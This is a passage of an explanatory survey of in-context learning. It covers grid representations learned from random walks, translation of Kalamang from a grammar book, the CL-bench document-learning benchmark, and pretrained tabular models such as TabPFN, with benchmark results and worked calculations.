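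The conclusion also may not extend to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer and which de Wynter left out of the study. Except with chain-of-thought prompts, the models tested could return no more than three tokens, so they had to count the zeros in a string within a single forward pass. A reasoning model can go through the string character by character, or propose a rule and check it against each example. De Wynter conjectures that such models would do better but remain brittle and uneven. A later experiment with an invented map is relevant to this conjecture.

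### A map from a random walk

The formal tasks test only a model's answers, but Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, also looked for an invented structure in the model's hidden states. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid and generated a random walk, a list in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before. The model, usually Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, read the list and predicted the next word. The prompt did not mention the grid. They measured the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours, which reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words in a later replication.

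They then averaged the hidden states for each word in a late layer and plotted them using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. After a long enough walk, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. Other layouts, such as rings and honeycombs, appeared in the same way. To measure the match, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ of all neighbouring words:

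$$E=\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the words "apple", "car", "bird" and "water" stand in a row, and the model represents each by a single number. The energy is the sum of the squared differences between neighbors. If the numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the energy is $1+1+1=3$. If they are 0, 3, 1 and 2, it is $9+4+1=14$. In Llama, the energy fell as the walk grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict.

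Another experiment used a ring of weekdays in scrambled order. The normal weekly cycle remained in the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model's predictions followed the new ring when the context was long enough. As with flipped labels, the examples could change what the model predicted without erasing what it had learned in pretraining.

A simpler possibility is that the model just remembers which word followed which. If a graph has $n$ words and the context contains $l$ of them, picked at random, the chance that the current word has already appeared is

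$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l.$$

For a ring of 50 words, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once is 64% after 50 words. Park and colleagues found that Llama's accuracy did not track this probability as the sequence grew, or the probability that a word had appeared at least twice. It rose slowly at first and then faster. That rules out a perfect memory for pairs, but not an imperfect one that becomes reliable only after a pair has appeared several times.

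### Structure or by-product?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) gives such an explanation. In a random walk, any word that followed the current word earlier is a valid next word, so an induction head can solve the task by copying it. Ablation supported this. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 30%. Removing 32 other heads at random left it near 85%.

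The map's grid remained visible without the induction heads, even though accuracy had collapsed, but it disappeared without the previous-token heads. The article proposes that the map is a by-product of the previous-token heads. Because the previous word in a walk is always a neighbour, a word's average hidden state comes to contain a little of each of its neighbours.

A small calculation shows why this produces a map. Suppose four words in a row start with unrelated vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of length 1, at right angles to each other, so that the squared distance between any two is 2. Now add to each vector the average of its neighbours:

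$$a+b,\qquad b+\tfrac12(a+c),\qquad c+\tfrac12(b+d),\qquad d+c.$$

The squared distance from the first word is now 0.5 to the second, 2.5 to the third and 4 to the fourth. These distances follow the order of the row, although no step used the whole row. The ICLR Blogposts article obtained a clear 4-by-4 grid from random vectors with a single round of this mixing.

As the article says, the explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text but the grid becomes visible only much later. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) derives the map from a general bias in language models towards representations that change little between neighbours. Its proof involves gradual convergence as the context grows, which could explain the delay.

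Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying cannot be the full explanation. They mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the mix contained equal shares of each, both layouts were visible in separate directions in Llama's hidden states. The researchers would expect copying to produce a single blend instead. They also computed the average difference between the hidden states for grids and for rings. Adding this difference while the model processed a ring moved its preferences about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. So the model seems to keep some record of which graph it is processing.

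Another experiment by Kowalyshyn and colleagues is less convincing. They took the final hidden state from a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt. The model then favoured grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt, and by a late layer the hidden state may already contain an answer copied from that prompt. The researchers conclude that the model uses both copying and some knowledge of the structure.

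### Two steps across the grid

If a model has learned a map, it should be able to use it for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with a second task after the walk. A smaller version of their grid could look like this:

```
apple  bird  car
sand   milk  sun
rock   math  code
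```

The prompt shows only a walk over the grid, such as "apple bird milk math code sun car". It then gives examples of a rule, "apple" to "rock" and "bird" to "math", and the model must apply the rule to "car". The rule is to move two steps down, so the answer is "code". The model cannot find this by copying, because "code" never comes directly after "car" in the walk. It has to combine the step from "car" to "sun" with the step from "sun" to "code". It also has to use the examples to find the direction, since a walk alone does not show which way is down.

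Lepori and colleagues used grids of 16 and 25 words, and also simple lines. They usually gave ten examples of the rule and tested each condition with 1,000 random arrangements of the words. As a comparison, they included a one-step rule, which a model can often get right by guessing any word that was a neighbour in the walk. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a next word. The one at the end has a single neighbour, and for the other 14 a random neighbour is right half the time, so guessing scores

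$$\frac{1+14\cdot\frac12}{15}=53.3\%.$$

On the 4-by-4 grid, where words have up to four neighbours, the same strategy scores 33.3%.

Four open-weight models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2 13B, formed the map but did badly on the task. Their best results were around 40%, on the 4-by-4 grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule. For the two-step rule, this is not far above chance. Only eight pairs of words exist on that grid under that rule, and the prompt gave six of them. Those examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words, so guessing among the remaining words would be right one time in three.

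When Lepori and colleagues stated the coordinates of every word in the prompt, accuracy was usually much higher, and on the smaller grid it exceeded 75% for some models. This suggests that the rule itself was not the main difficulty. They also found that the hidden states of the same words encoded the map less accurately when the words appeared in the examples of the rule. They call such representations inert, meaning that researchers can read them from the hidden states but the model does not use them. Longer walks did not help, nor did prompts that first showed complete worked cases.

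A simpler experiment produced a similar failure. The models reliably named a valid next word when the walk was in their own partly written reply, which they only had to continue. When the walk was in the user's message and their answer came a few formatting tokens later, they struggled, even though the map in their hidden states was just as good. This fits the view that the map is largely a by-product, since a model that had learned where the words stand should still be able to use that information a few tokens later.

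### Reasoning models on the same task

Lepori and colleagues also gave the task to four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The examples were walks of 1,500 words on grids or 1,500 pairs of neighbours on lines. Some models did markedly better than the open-weight models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Most could still predict a valid next word, especially on grids. So they could identify which words were neighbours, but could not reliably use this to infer a rule about positions.

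Both Gemini models reached a ceiling score when the prompt included the layout, so they had no trouble inferring the rule from the examples but struggled to reconstruct the grid. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size, and the grading did not cover whether they had put any word in the right place. Telling the models the grid's size and that the examples mapped one position to another improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

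Written reasoning did not help consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did worse when the researchers limited it to 128 tokens of reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with none. The 5,000-token limit they normally set for the Gemini models probably does not explain the failures, even though rebuilding a grid of 25 words from a long list is laborious. The limit made little difference in preliminary runs, and GPT-5 had no limit.

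These results partly support de Wynter's conjecture. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but were still very uneven, scoring well on lines and poorly on grids for essentially the same rule. But the ceiling score shows that the unevenness need not come from a weakness in learning from examples. With the coordinates in the prompt, "two steps down" means adding 2 to a number, which is a familiar operation even though the words are unfamiliar. The Gemini models could learn that from a handful of examples, but they failed when they first had to build the objects the rule applied to.

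Newer models have since surpassed all of these, and neither study can show whether the latest ones would still fail. The coin experiments of Li and colleagues give one reason to expect some improvement, since two of the newer models accurately tracked evidence spread across a prompt. Rebuilding a grid starts with a similar task, because the model has to collect the neighbours of every word. But it then has to combine these lists into one layout, and the coin experiments did not test anything like that.

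## Can language models learn from a new grammar, manual or rulebook?

A grammar book or a manual states its rules in words, so a reader does not have to infer all of them from examples. If the content is new to the model, learning from such a text counts as in-context learning in the broad sense that Lampinen and colleagues proposed. This kind of learning is harder to test than learning from a list of examples, because a long text contains many kinds of information and a model may use only some of them.

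### One book about Kalamang

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence online. The linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of it in 2022, and Tanzer and colleagues (2023) used her book to build a test called Machine Translation from One Book. A model receives the grammar, a word list and a few hundred Kalamang sentences with English translations, then has to translate new sentences in both directions.

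Garrett Tanzer also took the test himself, to see how well a person could do with the same materials. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then worked on the translations over several weeks, consulting the sentence pairs and the internet. He did better than every model in the study, with Claude 2 coming closest.

In 2024, Google gave the materials to its long-context model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Our next-generation model*, announced that it learned to translate English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person" learning from the same content. Summarising the same results, however, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, write that the models in both studies failed to match the human learner. Both descriptions could be accurate if Gemini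 performed only slightly worse than the human.

The comparison with a person is unreliable in any case. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences, and that the human learner, who was not fluent, rated both Gemini's translations and his own.

### Sentences or explanations?

Aycock and colleagues also asked which part of the book was useful. They divided it into parallel examples (Kalamang sentences, phrases and words with their translations) and grammatical explanations, which make up about 82% of the book. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than the one in Google's announcement, and had it translate 100 sentences. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of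 a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's parallel examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five examples for each word to translate | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The model clearly learned from its prompt, since it could hardly translate without one. But adding the book's explanations to the parallel examples didn't help it translate into English. When it translated into Kalamang, the whole book beat the examples alone by 3.6 points, but by only 0.7 once the researchers laid out the examples more cleanly, with word-by-word analyses. A few examples chosen to match the words of each sentence did even better, though they were less than 1% as long as the book.

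The explanations helped on their own, but they mention many Kalamang words, and a plain word list helped more. Across all the prompts, the score rose with the share of the test vocabulary that the prompt contained, and the whole book scored about as well as its vocabulary predicted. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model used the explanations effectively for translation. In Guarani, which the model already knew a little, the whole book lowered scores, from 26.6 to 22.2 for translation into Guarani, while the parallel examples alone left them nearly unchanged at 25.8.

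These results are strong evidence that the Kalamang scores do not show a model learning grammar from a description, but weaker evidence that models cannot do so. An explanation of word order cannot supply the word for "dog", and scores based on overlap depend more on correct words than on correct grammar. Visser also wrote the book for linguists rather than learners, and its explanations probably lost some of their meaning when the researchers removed the examples discussed in them.

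Aycock and colleagues found some use for grammatical information. They used a database of language features, such as word order and noun cases, to list the features of Kalamang and English, and added this list to the parallel examples. The list made the model better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, by up to 3 percentage points. When the model had to label the parts of words, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 46.1%, a very small difference on a test of 447 words.

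### Translating from rules alone

Petty and colleagues removed the example sentences. They invented pairs of languages and described each pair in a formal grammar, in which every rule has one half for each language. In an illustration with real languages, one rule pairs "verb, object" in English with "object, verb" in Japanese, and others pair individual words. Together they turn "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu", literally "I the box open". The models received the grammar for an invented pair and had to translate a sentence from one language into the other. Only an exactly correct translation counted.

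GPT-5 translated almost perfectly with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. It did about equally well whether the target language put the object before the verb, as Basque does, or the object first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. This suggests that it followed the stated rules rather than relying on familiar word orders. So a model can learn a new mapping from a description without any sample translations, although the formal notation is probably familiar from textbooks and programming.

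Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, and it also fell for longer sentences. The drop for longer sentences is partly due to exact scoring, which counts a translation as correct only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 98% of the time, independently, would get 90% of five-word sentences right but only 67% of twenty-word sentences. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, making up a word or leaving one untranslated, so finding the right entry in a long list was apparently a bigger problem than applying the grammar.

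Training can also improve how well models use such materials. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate other rare languages with dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages in the prompt. They rewarded translations that overlapped more with the reference. On Kalamang, which they had left out of the training, the score rose from 25.6 to 34.6 on a scale similar to the one above. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations reached 28.6, but it made the model much worse on four other new languages. The reward apparently taught the model a skill that carries over to new languages. But some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required form, and the experiment doesn't show which of the materials the model learned to use.

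### A benchmark of new documents

CL-bench covers a much wider range of texts. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 criteria for grading the answers. Each context, with its tasks and criteria, took about 20 hours of expert work. The experts made the content new by inventing it (such as the laws of a fictional country), altering real material (such as a scientific definition), or using obscure or very recent sources (such as the manual of a newly released product).

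| Category | Typical context | Tasks | GPT-5.1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | A fictional legal system with past cases | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | A new game or programming language | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | A product manual or workflow | 471 | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Measurements that follow an unstated law | 199 | 18.1% |

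GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score of the ten models, 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from a sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them, so its answers depended heavily on the documents. Later models may depend less on the documents for the third kind of content, because a manual that was new in 2025 can end up in their training data.

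Dou and colleagues write that the knowledge in these tasks is new, but that the model reasons about it with abilities it already has. Solving a task therefore shows that a model can learn unfamiliar facts and rules, but not that it has learned a new way of reasoning.

The last category resembles learning from examples, because the model has to infer a law from data. Models scored about 6 points lower on it than on the other categories, and Dou and colleagues conclude that models find induction harder than applying stated rules. That may be true, but these contexts were also the longest, averaging 16,700 tokens, about twice the average in the first category. And on the tasks with experimental data, GPT-5.1 scored 31.1%, well above its overall average.

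### When every criterion must pass

An answer solves a CL-bench task only if it meets every criterion, and a task has 16.6 criteria on average. Suppose a model meets each criterion with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It then solves a typical task with a probability of

$$0.9^{16.6}\approx 0.17,$$

which happens to be the average score of the ten models. A score of 23.7% would require about 92% per criterion. Real criteria are not independent, since one misunderstanding can violate several at once, so the share that the models actually met may have been much lower. But the calculation shows that a low score does not have to mean that a model learned little.

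In one task, GPT-5.2 had to work out the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field. It gave the correct angle but failed because it did not state the units of the position data or justify the direction it assumed for the field. *ContextGuard* (2026) likewise notes that a model can follow the main line of reasoning and still fail on a few scattered requirements. The rule also makes the 0.9% score without context less informative than it looks, because an answer from memory that met all but one criterion would count as a failure.

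GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and two other models agreed with its judgments more than 90% of the time. If that figure refers to whole tasks, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that rejected every answer would agree with GPT-5.1 about 80% of the time.

### Learning, reading and following instructions

The length of the documents explains some of the failures. Most models solved roughly 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2%. The texts fit into the models' context windows. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) gives a median length of 20,000 characters, which is only a few pages, and reports that even the longest context fit uncut into four open-weight models. The models also failed most tasks with short contexts, so length cannot be the whole problem.

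Some failures also involve not following instructions. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 35.3% broke a formatting requirement, but it is unclear how many of these would otherwise have passed, because one answer can contain several kinds of error. Dou and colleagues also found that 55.3% of the failed answers ignored something in the context and 61.5% misused the context. Models with higher scores tended to ignore less, but all ten misused the context in at least 60% of their failures.

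Misuse comes closest to a failure to learn, but the categories are hard to separate in practice. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to call a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro refused because the function was not in the manual, then wrote an alternative procedure that left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance. Its explanation mentioned a related error code, so it had evidently processed at least part of the safety rules, but it is difficult to tell whether it misinterpreted them or simply missed a step.

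*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the requirements for a correct answer back to the task and the context. Of these requirements, 71.6% were stated outright in the text, and only 2% had to come from an implicit example. Many failures therefore probably occur because the model doesn't notice or apply a stated rule, rather than because it can't infer a hidden one.

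Comparing each task with an equally long and strict one about familiar material would separate these causes better. If models did just as badly on the familiar version, novelty would not be the problem. CL-bench has no such control. It also has no human scores, so nobody knows how many of its tasks a careful reader without expert knowledge could solve.

### Later scores and written notes

Newer models did not always score higher. In the original study, GPT-5.2 reached 18.1%, below GPT-5.1's 23.7%. *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 19.2% for Kimi K2.5, against 17.6% for its predecessor in the original study. A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses messier everyday material such as bank statements. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* lists GPT-5.5 as the top scorer on it, at 22.2%, but the tasks are different, so this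 does not show whether GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5.1 on the original ones. The 23.7% is a result from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

Si and colleagues tried to raise scores by having a model write down what it needs from a context before it sees the real tasks. Their method, Ctx2Skill, leaves the weights unchanged and works in rounds:

1. One copy of the model reads the context and writes five practice tasks with grading criteria.
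2. A second copy tries to solve them with the help of its notes, which Si and colleagues call skills.
3. GPT-5.1 grades the answers.
4. Further copies study the failures and revise the notes. They also use the solved tasks to make the next practice tasks harder.

After five rounds, the method tests each version of the notes on a selection of easy and hard practice tasks and keeps the best one. This step matters because the practice tasks became more extreme over the rounds and the later notes became less useful. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% on CL-bench with notes from the first round and 14.7% with notes from the fifth.

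| Model | Context only | Notes written in one pass | Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

Writing notes in one pass added about one point, so most of the gain came from practising and correcting mistakes. GPT-5.1's gain is partly due to a lower starting point, because Si and colleagues ran it at its default reasoning effort. Its best score with notes is only 2.1 points above the 23.7% that Dou and colleagues measured at high effort.

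The notes add no facts about the subject to those already in the context, so the models had evidently failed to use some of what they had read. But GPT-5.1 graded both the practice tasks and the benchmark, so the notes may partly record what kind of answer this grader scores highly. GPT-5.1 is also a stronger model than GPT-4.1 and could spot mistakes that GPT-4.1 might have missed, so GPT-4.1's gain of 5.4 points does not show how much it could have learned by checking its own work.

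## Can a pretrained learner beat hand-designed algorithms on tables?

A language model can find something familiar in almost any document, even the manual of an invented product, but much less in a table of numbers with no column names. Some networks pretrain only on artificial tables and then learn from real ones in context. They now usually predict better than the best conventional programs on real tables of up to about 100,000 rows.

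### The usual way to learn from a table

Suppose a hospital keeps a table with one row per patient. Most columns contain measurements such as age and blood pressure, and the last records whether the patient returned within a month. The task is to predict the last column for new patients. In prompting terms, each complete row is a demonstration and the new patient is the question. A task like this is classification if the missing value is a category and regression if it is a number.

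For decades, the standard tool was gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose four flats of 40, 50, 90 and 100 square metres cost 200, 220, 380 and 400 thousand euros. The program first predicts the average price, 300 thousand, for every flat. This is 100 and 80 thousand too high for the two small flats, and 80 and 100 thousand too low for the two large ones. A tree that splits the flats at 70 square metres can subtract 90 thousand from the small flats' predictions and add 90 thousand to the large ones', which leaves errors of only 10 thousand. The next tree corrects those errors, and the process often continues for hundreds of trees. Programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost usually add only a fraction of each correction, to avoid fitting chance details too closely.

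Questions of this kind suit tables well. They depend only on the order of the values in a column, so units and extreme values matter little, and a tree can ignore a useless column. An ordinary neural network has to learn to handle units, extreme values and useless columns from the same few hundred or few thousand rows. *Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) associates the strength of boosted trees especially with small samples, mixed column types and irregular data. However, a user who wants the best results has to try many settings for each new table, such as the number and depth of the trees.

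### Pretraining on invented tables

A prior-fitted network acquires its learning procedure in pretraining instead. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* introduced the method in 2021. It works as follows:

1. The researchers write a program that generates random datasets. This program is the prior.
2. The program generates one dataset, and the researchers hide the labels of some rows.
3. A transformer reads the other rows with their labels, then predicts the hidden labels.
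4. Training adjusts the weights to make the true labels more probable.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with new datasets, typically millions of them.
6. The researchers freeze the weights and give the network a real table, which it treats like any other dataset.

A perfectly trained network would output the posterior predictive, so the prior determines its predictions. The 2021 paper used priors such as Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. Its networks approximated the posterior predictive orders of magnitude faster than standard statistical methods.

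TabPFN, which the company Prior Labs now develops, applies this method to tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a prior made of structural causal models, in which the value of each variable depends on its causes and random noise. The generator draws a random graph of causes and effects, picks a function for each variable and fills in the values. It then selects some variables as columns and one as the label.

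A very small example, without noise, could look like this. The variables $a$ and $b$ are random, and the others depend on them.

| $a$ | $b$ | $c=\max(a,b)$ | $d=c-2a$ | Label: is $c$ above 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −3 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

If the network receives only $a$, $d$ and the label, it can still predict the label perfectly, because $c=d+2a$. But it has to infer from the rows that the label is "yes" when $d+2a$ exceeds 2.5. The column $d$ is an effect of $c$, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. Real tables contain both columns that are causes and columns that are effects.

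The actual prior is far more varied and includes categories, spatial patterns, changes over time and tasks where the hidden rows differ in kind from the labelled ones. TabPFN-3 trained on more than 8 trillion tokens of such data and on no real tables.

### Attention between rows and columns

The first TabPFN turned each row into one vector and let the rows attend to one another. From version 2 on, the network kept separate vectors for the cells of a row (or for small groups of them) and alternated between attention within rows and attention within columns. The first can relate a patient's blood pressure to the same patient's age, and the second can compare it with other patients' blood pressure. This improved the predictions but made large tables harder to process, because the computation needed to compare rows grows with the square of the number of rows and also with the number of columns.

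TabPFN-3 uses a design that needs less computation, which Prior Labs adapted from a rival model, TabICL. It first processes each column to capture how its values are distributed. Then it combines the cells of each row into a vector of fixed size, and finally it applies attention across the rows. The computation in this last step no longer grows with the number of columns.

For classification, TabPFN-3 predicts by a weighted vote among the labelled rows. If $y_n$ marks the class of row $n$, the predicted probabilities are

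$$p=\sum_n \alpha_n y_n,\qquad \sum_n\alpha_n=1,$$

averaged over several attention heads. If three rows have the labels "yes", "no" and "yes" and the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of "yes" is 0.8. This is again a soft version of the nearest-neighbour method. But the network computes the row vectors from the whole table, so what counts as similar can change from table to table. The vote also means that every predicted class must come from the table itself.

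### From a thousand rows to a million

TabPFN's limits have grown quickly, as the figures from Prior Labs show.

| Version | Published | Rows | Columns | Parameters (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million |
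| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The first version of TabPFN handled only classification with clean numerical data. Version 2, published in *Nature*, added support for categories, missing values and outliers. According to Prior Labs, it was the first pretrained model for tables to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. TabPFN-3's column limit depends on the number of rows. Prior Labs validated it on 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns and on 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. Even the largest of these networks is far smaller than a modern language model.

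### Results on TabArena

Most of the evidence comes from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues selected from 1,053 candidates (*TabArena*, 2025). The datasets contain between 748 and 150,000 rows and cover fields such as finance and healthcare (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). The benchmark fixes the split into training and test rows in advance, so every method gets the same data (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026). Conventional programs can run with default settings, with tuned settings or as an ensemble that combines several tuned versions.

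When the benchmark launched in June 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that boosted trees were still strong. Neural networks trained from scratch had caught up, given enough time and ensembling, and pretrained models did best on the smaller datasets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) then reported a 100% win rate on classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, and 87% on larger ones, but against XGBoost with default settings, which is a weak baseline. In May 2026, TabPFN-3 won over 80% of comparisons with tuned ensembles of each of the three tree programs. It also won 56% against AutoGluon 1.5, a system that combines many kinds of model and had four hours for tuning. AutoGluon itself included TabPFN v2, so this was not a comparison with purely conventional methods.

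TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. On the usual scale, a lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

which is 76% for 200 points and 91% for 400. Elo counts how often a method wins but not by how much. A second measure, improvability, gives the average share of a method's error that a user could remove by switching to the best method for each dataset. The table shows some of the scores in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

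| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability | Fitting time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1866 | 7.0% | 1.8 s |
| TabFM | Pretrained | 1780 | 6.1% | 17 s |
| EXAONE-Tabular | Pretrained | 1747 | 9.0% | 1.9 s |
| AutoGluon 1.6 | Mixed ensemble | 1737 | 8.8% | 12 s |
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained | 1631 | 11.0% | 1.3 s |
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained | 1565 | 11.8% | 0.7 s |
| RealMLP | Neural network, tuned ensemble | 1474 | 14.3% | 2,951 s |
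| LightGBM | Trees, tuned ensemble | 1404 | 16.4% | 417 s |
| XGBoost | Trees, default settings | 1203 | 20.1% | 1.9 s |

The 462-point gap between TabPFN-3.5 and LightGBM corresponds to TabPFN-3.5 winning about 93% of the time, though by modest margins. Very roughly, the two improvability figures imply that its errors are about 10% smaller than LightGBM's, since $0.836/0.930\approx0.90$. The fitting times exclude pretraining, which takes an enormous amount of computation but doesn't have to be repeated for each table.

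It is less clear which pretrained model is best. TabPFN-3.5 and Google's TabFM, released in June 2026, have overlapping error margins on Elo, and TabFM has the better improvability. Prior Labs attributes this advantage mainly to two datasets that both models almost solve, where tiny differences in error become large percentages. But even TabICLv2, the lowest-ranked pretrained model in the table, is ahead of LightGBM by more than the margins of error.

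The developer reported these figures for its own product, and the benchmark is not fully independent of the company because two of TabArena's maintainers work there. Another maintainer helped create both TabICLv2 and RealMLP. But the code is public, and rival teams have reasons to look for mistakes. Google's model and TabICLv2 also had strong results, so the advantage over trees is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of TabPFN.

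### Where tuned methods still win

TabArena splits its rows at random, which can make a problem easier than it is in practice. A bank looking for past fraud can reasonably learn from some old transactions and test on others, and researchers call this kind of data IID (independent and identically distributed). But to block fraud next month, the bank has to predict transactions later than any it learned from. Grouped data poses a related difficulty, for example when a model learns from some hospitals and has to make predictions for another.

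In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, BeyondArena, to cover such cases. They selected 142 datasets from 1,128 candidates and compared three pretrained models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight conventional methods. The pretrained models were significantly better on half of the datasets. On another 20%, at least one of them matched the best conventional method, and on the remaining 30% (42 datasets) they were clearly worse.

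The losses were concentrated among grouped, temporal, wide and very large tables, and among those whose columns contained many categories. These properties often occur together, so Purucker and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate their effects. Only grouped data and having more than 100,000 training rows were significant. The apparent weakness on temporal data mostly reflected size, since 57% of the temporal datasets were that large. The result for grouped data may partly reflect the researchers' usual practice of removing the column that identifies the group, since TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better when they left it in.

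Purucker and colleagues' result for large tables conflicts with what Prior Labs reported for TabPFN-3. Prior Labs chose 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million training rows and found that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. Purucker and colleagues tested TabPFN-3 on 22 large datasets, and it fell far behind conventional methods. The choice of datasets may explain some of the difference, since those Prior Labs chose had no more than 200 columns. Prior Labs also compared TabPFN-3 mainly with trees and TabICLv2, whereas Purucker and colleagues' benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tuned neural networks. The less favourable result seems more credible, because several of the researchers who produced it work for Prior Labs and had no obvious reason to make the model look bad.

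TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the gap. Prior Labs reports that it ranks first overall on BeyondArena and matches the best conventional methods on grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows. On the full benchmark, which includes larger tables, tuned ensembles of neural networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large data. Prior Labs also gave its own models the group column in some cases where the original procedure removes it, so the comparison on grouped data is not quite like for like.

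Width causes a separate problem, because compressing each row into one vector can lose information that later steps need when a table is both long and wide. By default, each run of TabPFN-3 uses at most 200 columns, so for wider tables it combines runs on different selections of columns. On six mostly biomedical datasets with 102 to 322 rows and up to 22,215 columns, it needed 32 runs to get the best score. With the same number of runs, a variant of TabPFN-2.5 sometimes did slightly better.

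A small table can be difficult too. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) tested TabPFN v2 on artificial shapes for which the true probability of each class was known. One experiment used points around a warped circle and made the task harder with noise, irrelevant columns and stronger warping. TabPFN's predictions differed from those of the best possible rule on 1.5% of points at the three easiest levels and on 22.3% at the three hardest. The average gap between its predicted probability and the true one rose from 0.022 to 0.244. Any method would do worse on the harder levels, but one that closely approximated the right posterior would also become less certain. TabPFN was often overconfident instead, perhaps because its prior contained few shapes like these.

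### The role of the prior

To see how much the prior matters, Bouadi and colleagues trained the same small network several times, changing only the artificial data. Each training run used 40,000 datasets with 3 to 50 columns. They tested each trained network on real classification datasets, 21 from TabArena and 31 from OpenML-CC18. The scores are ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

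| Prior | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
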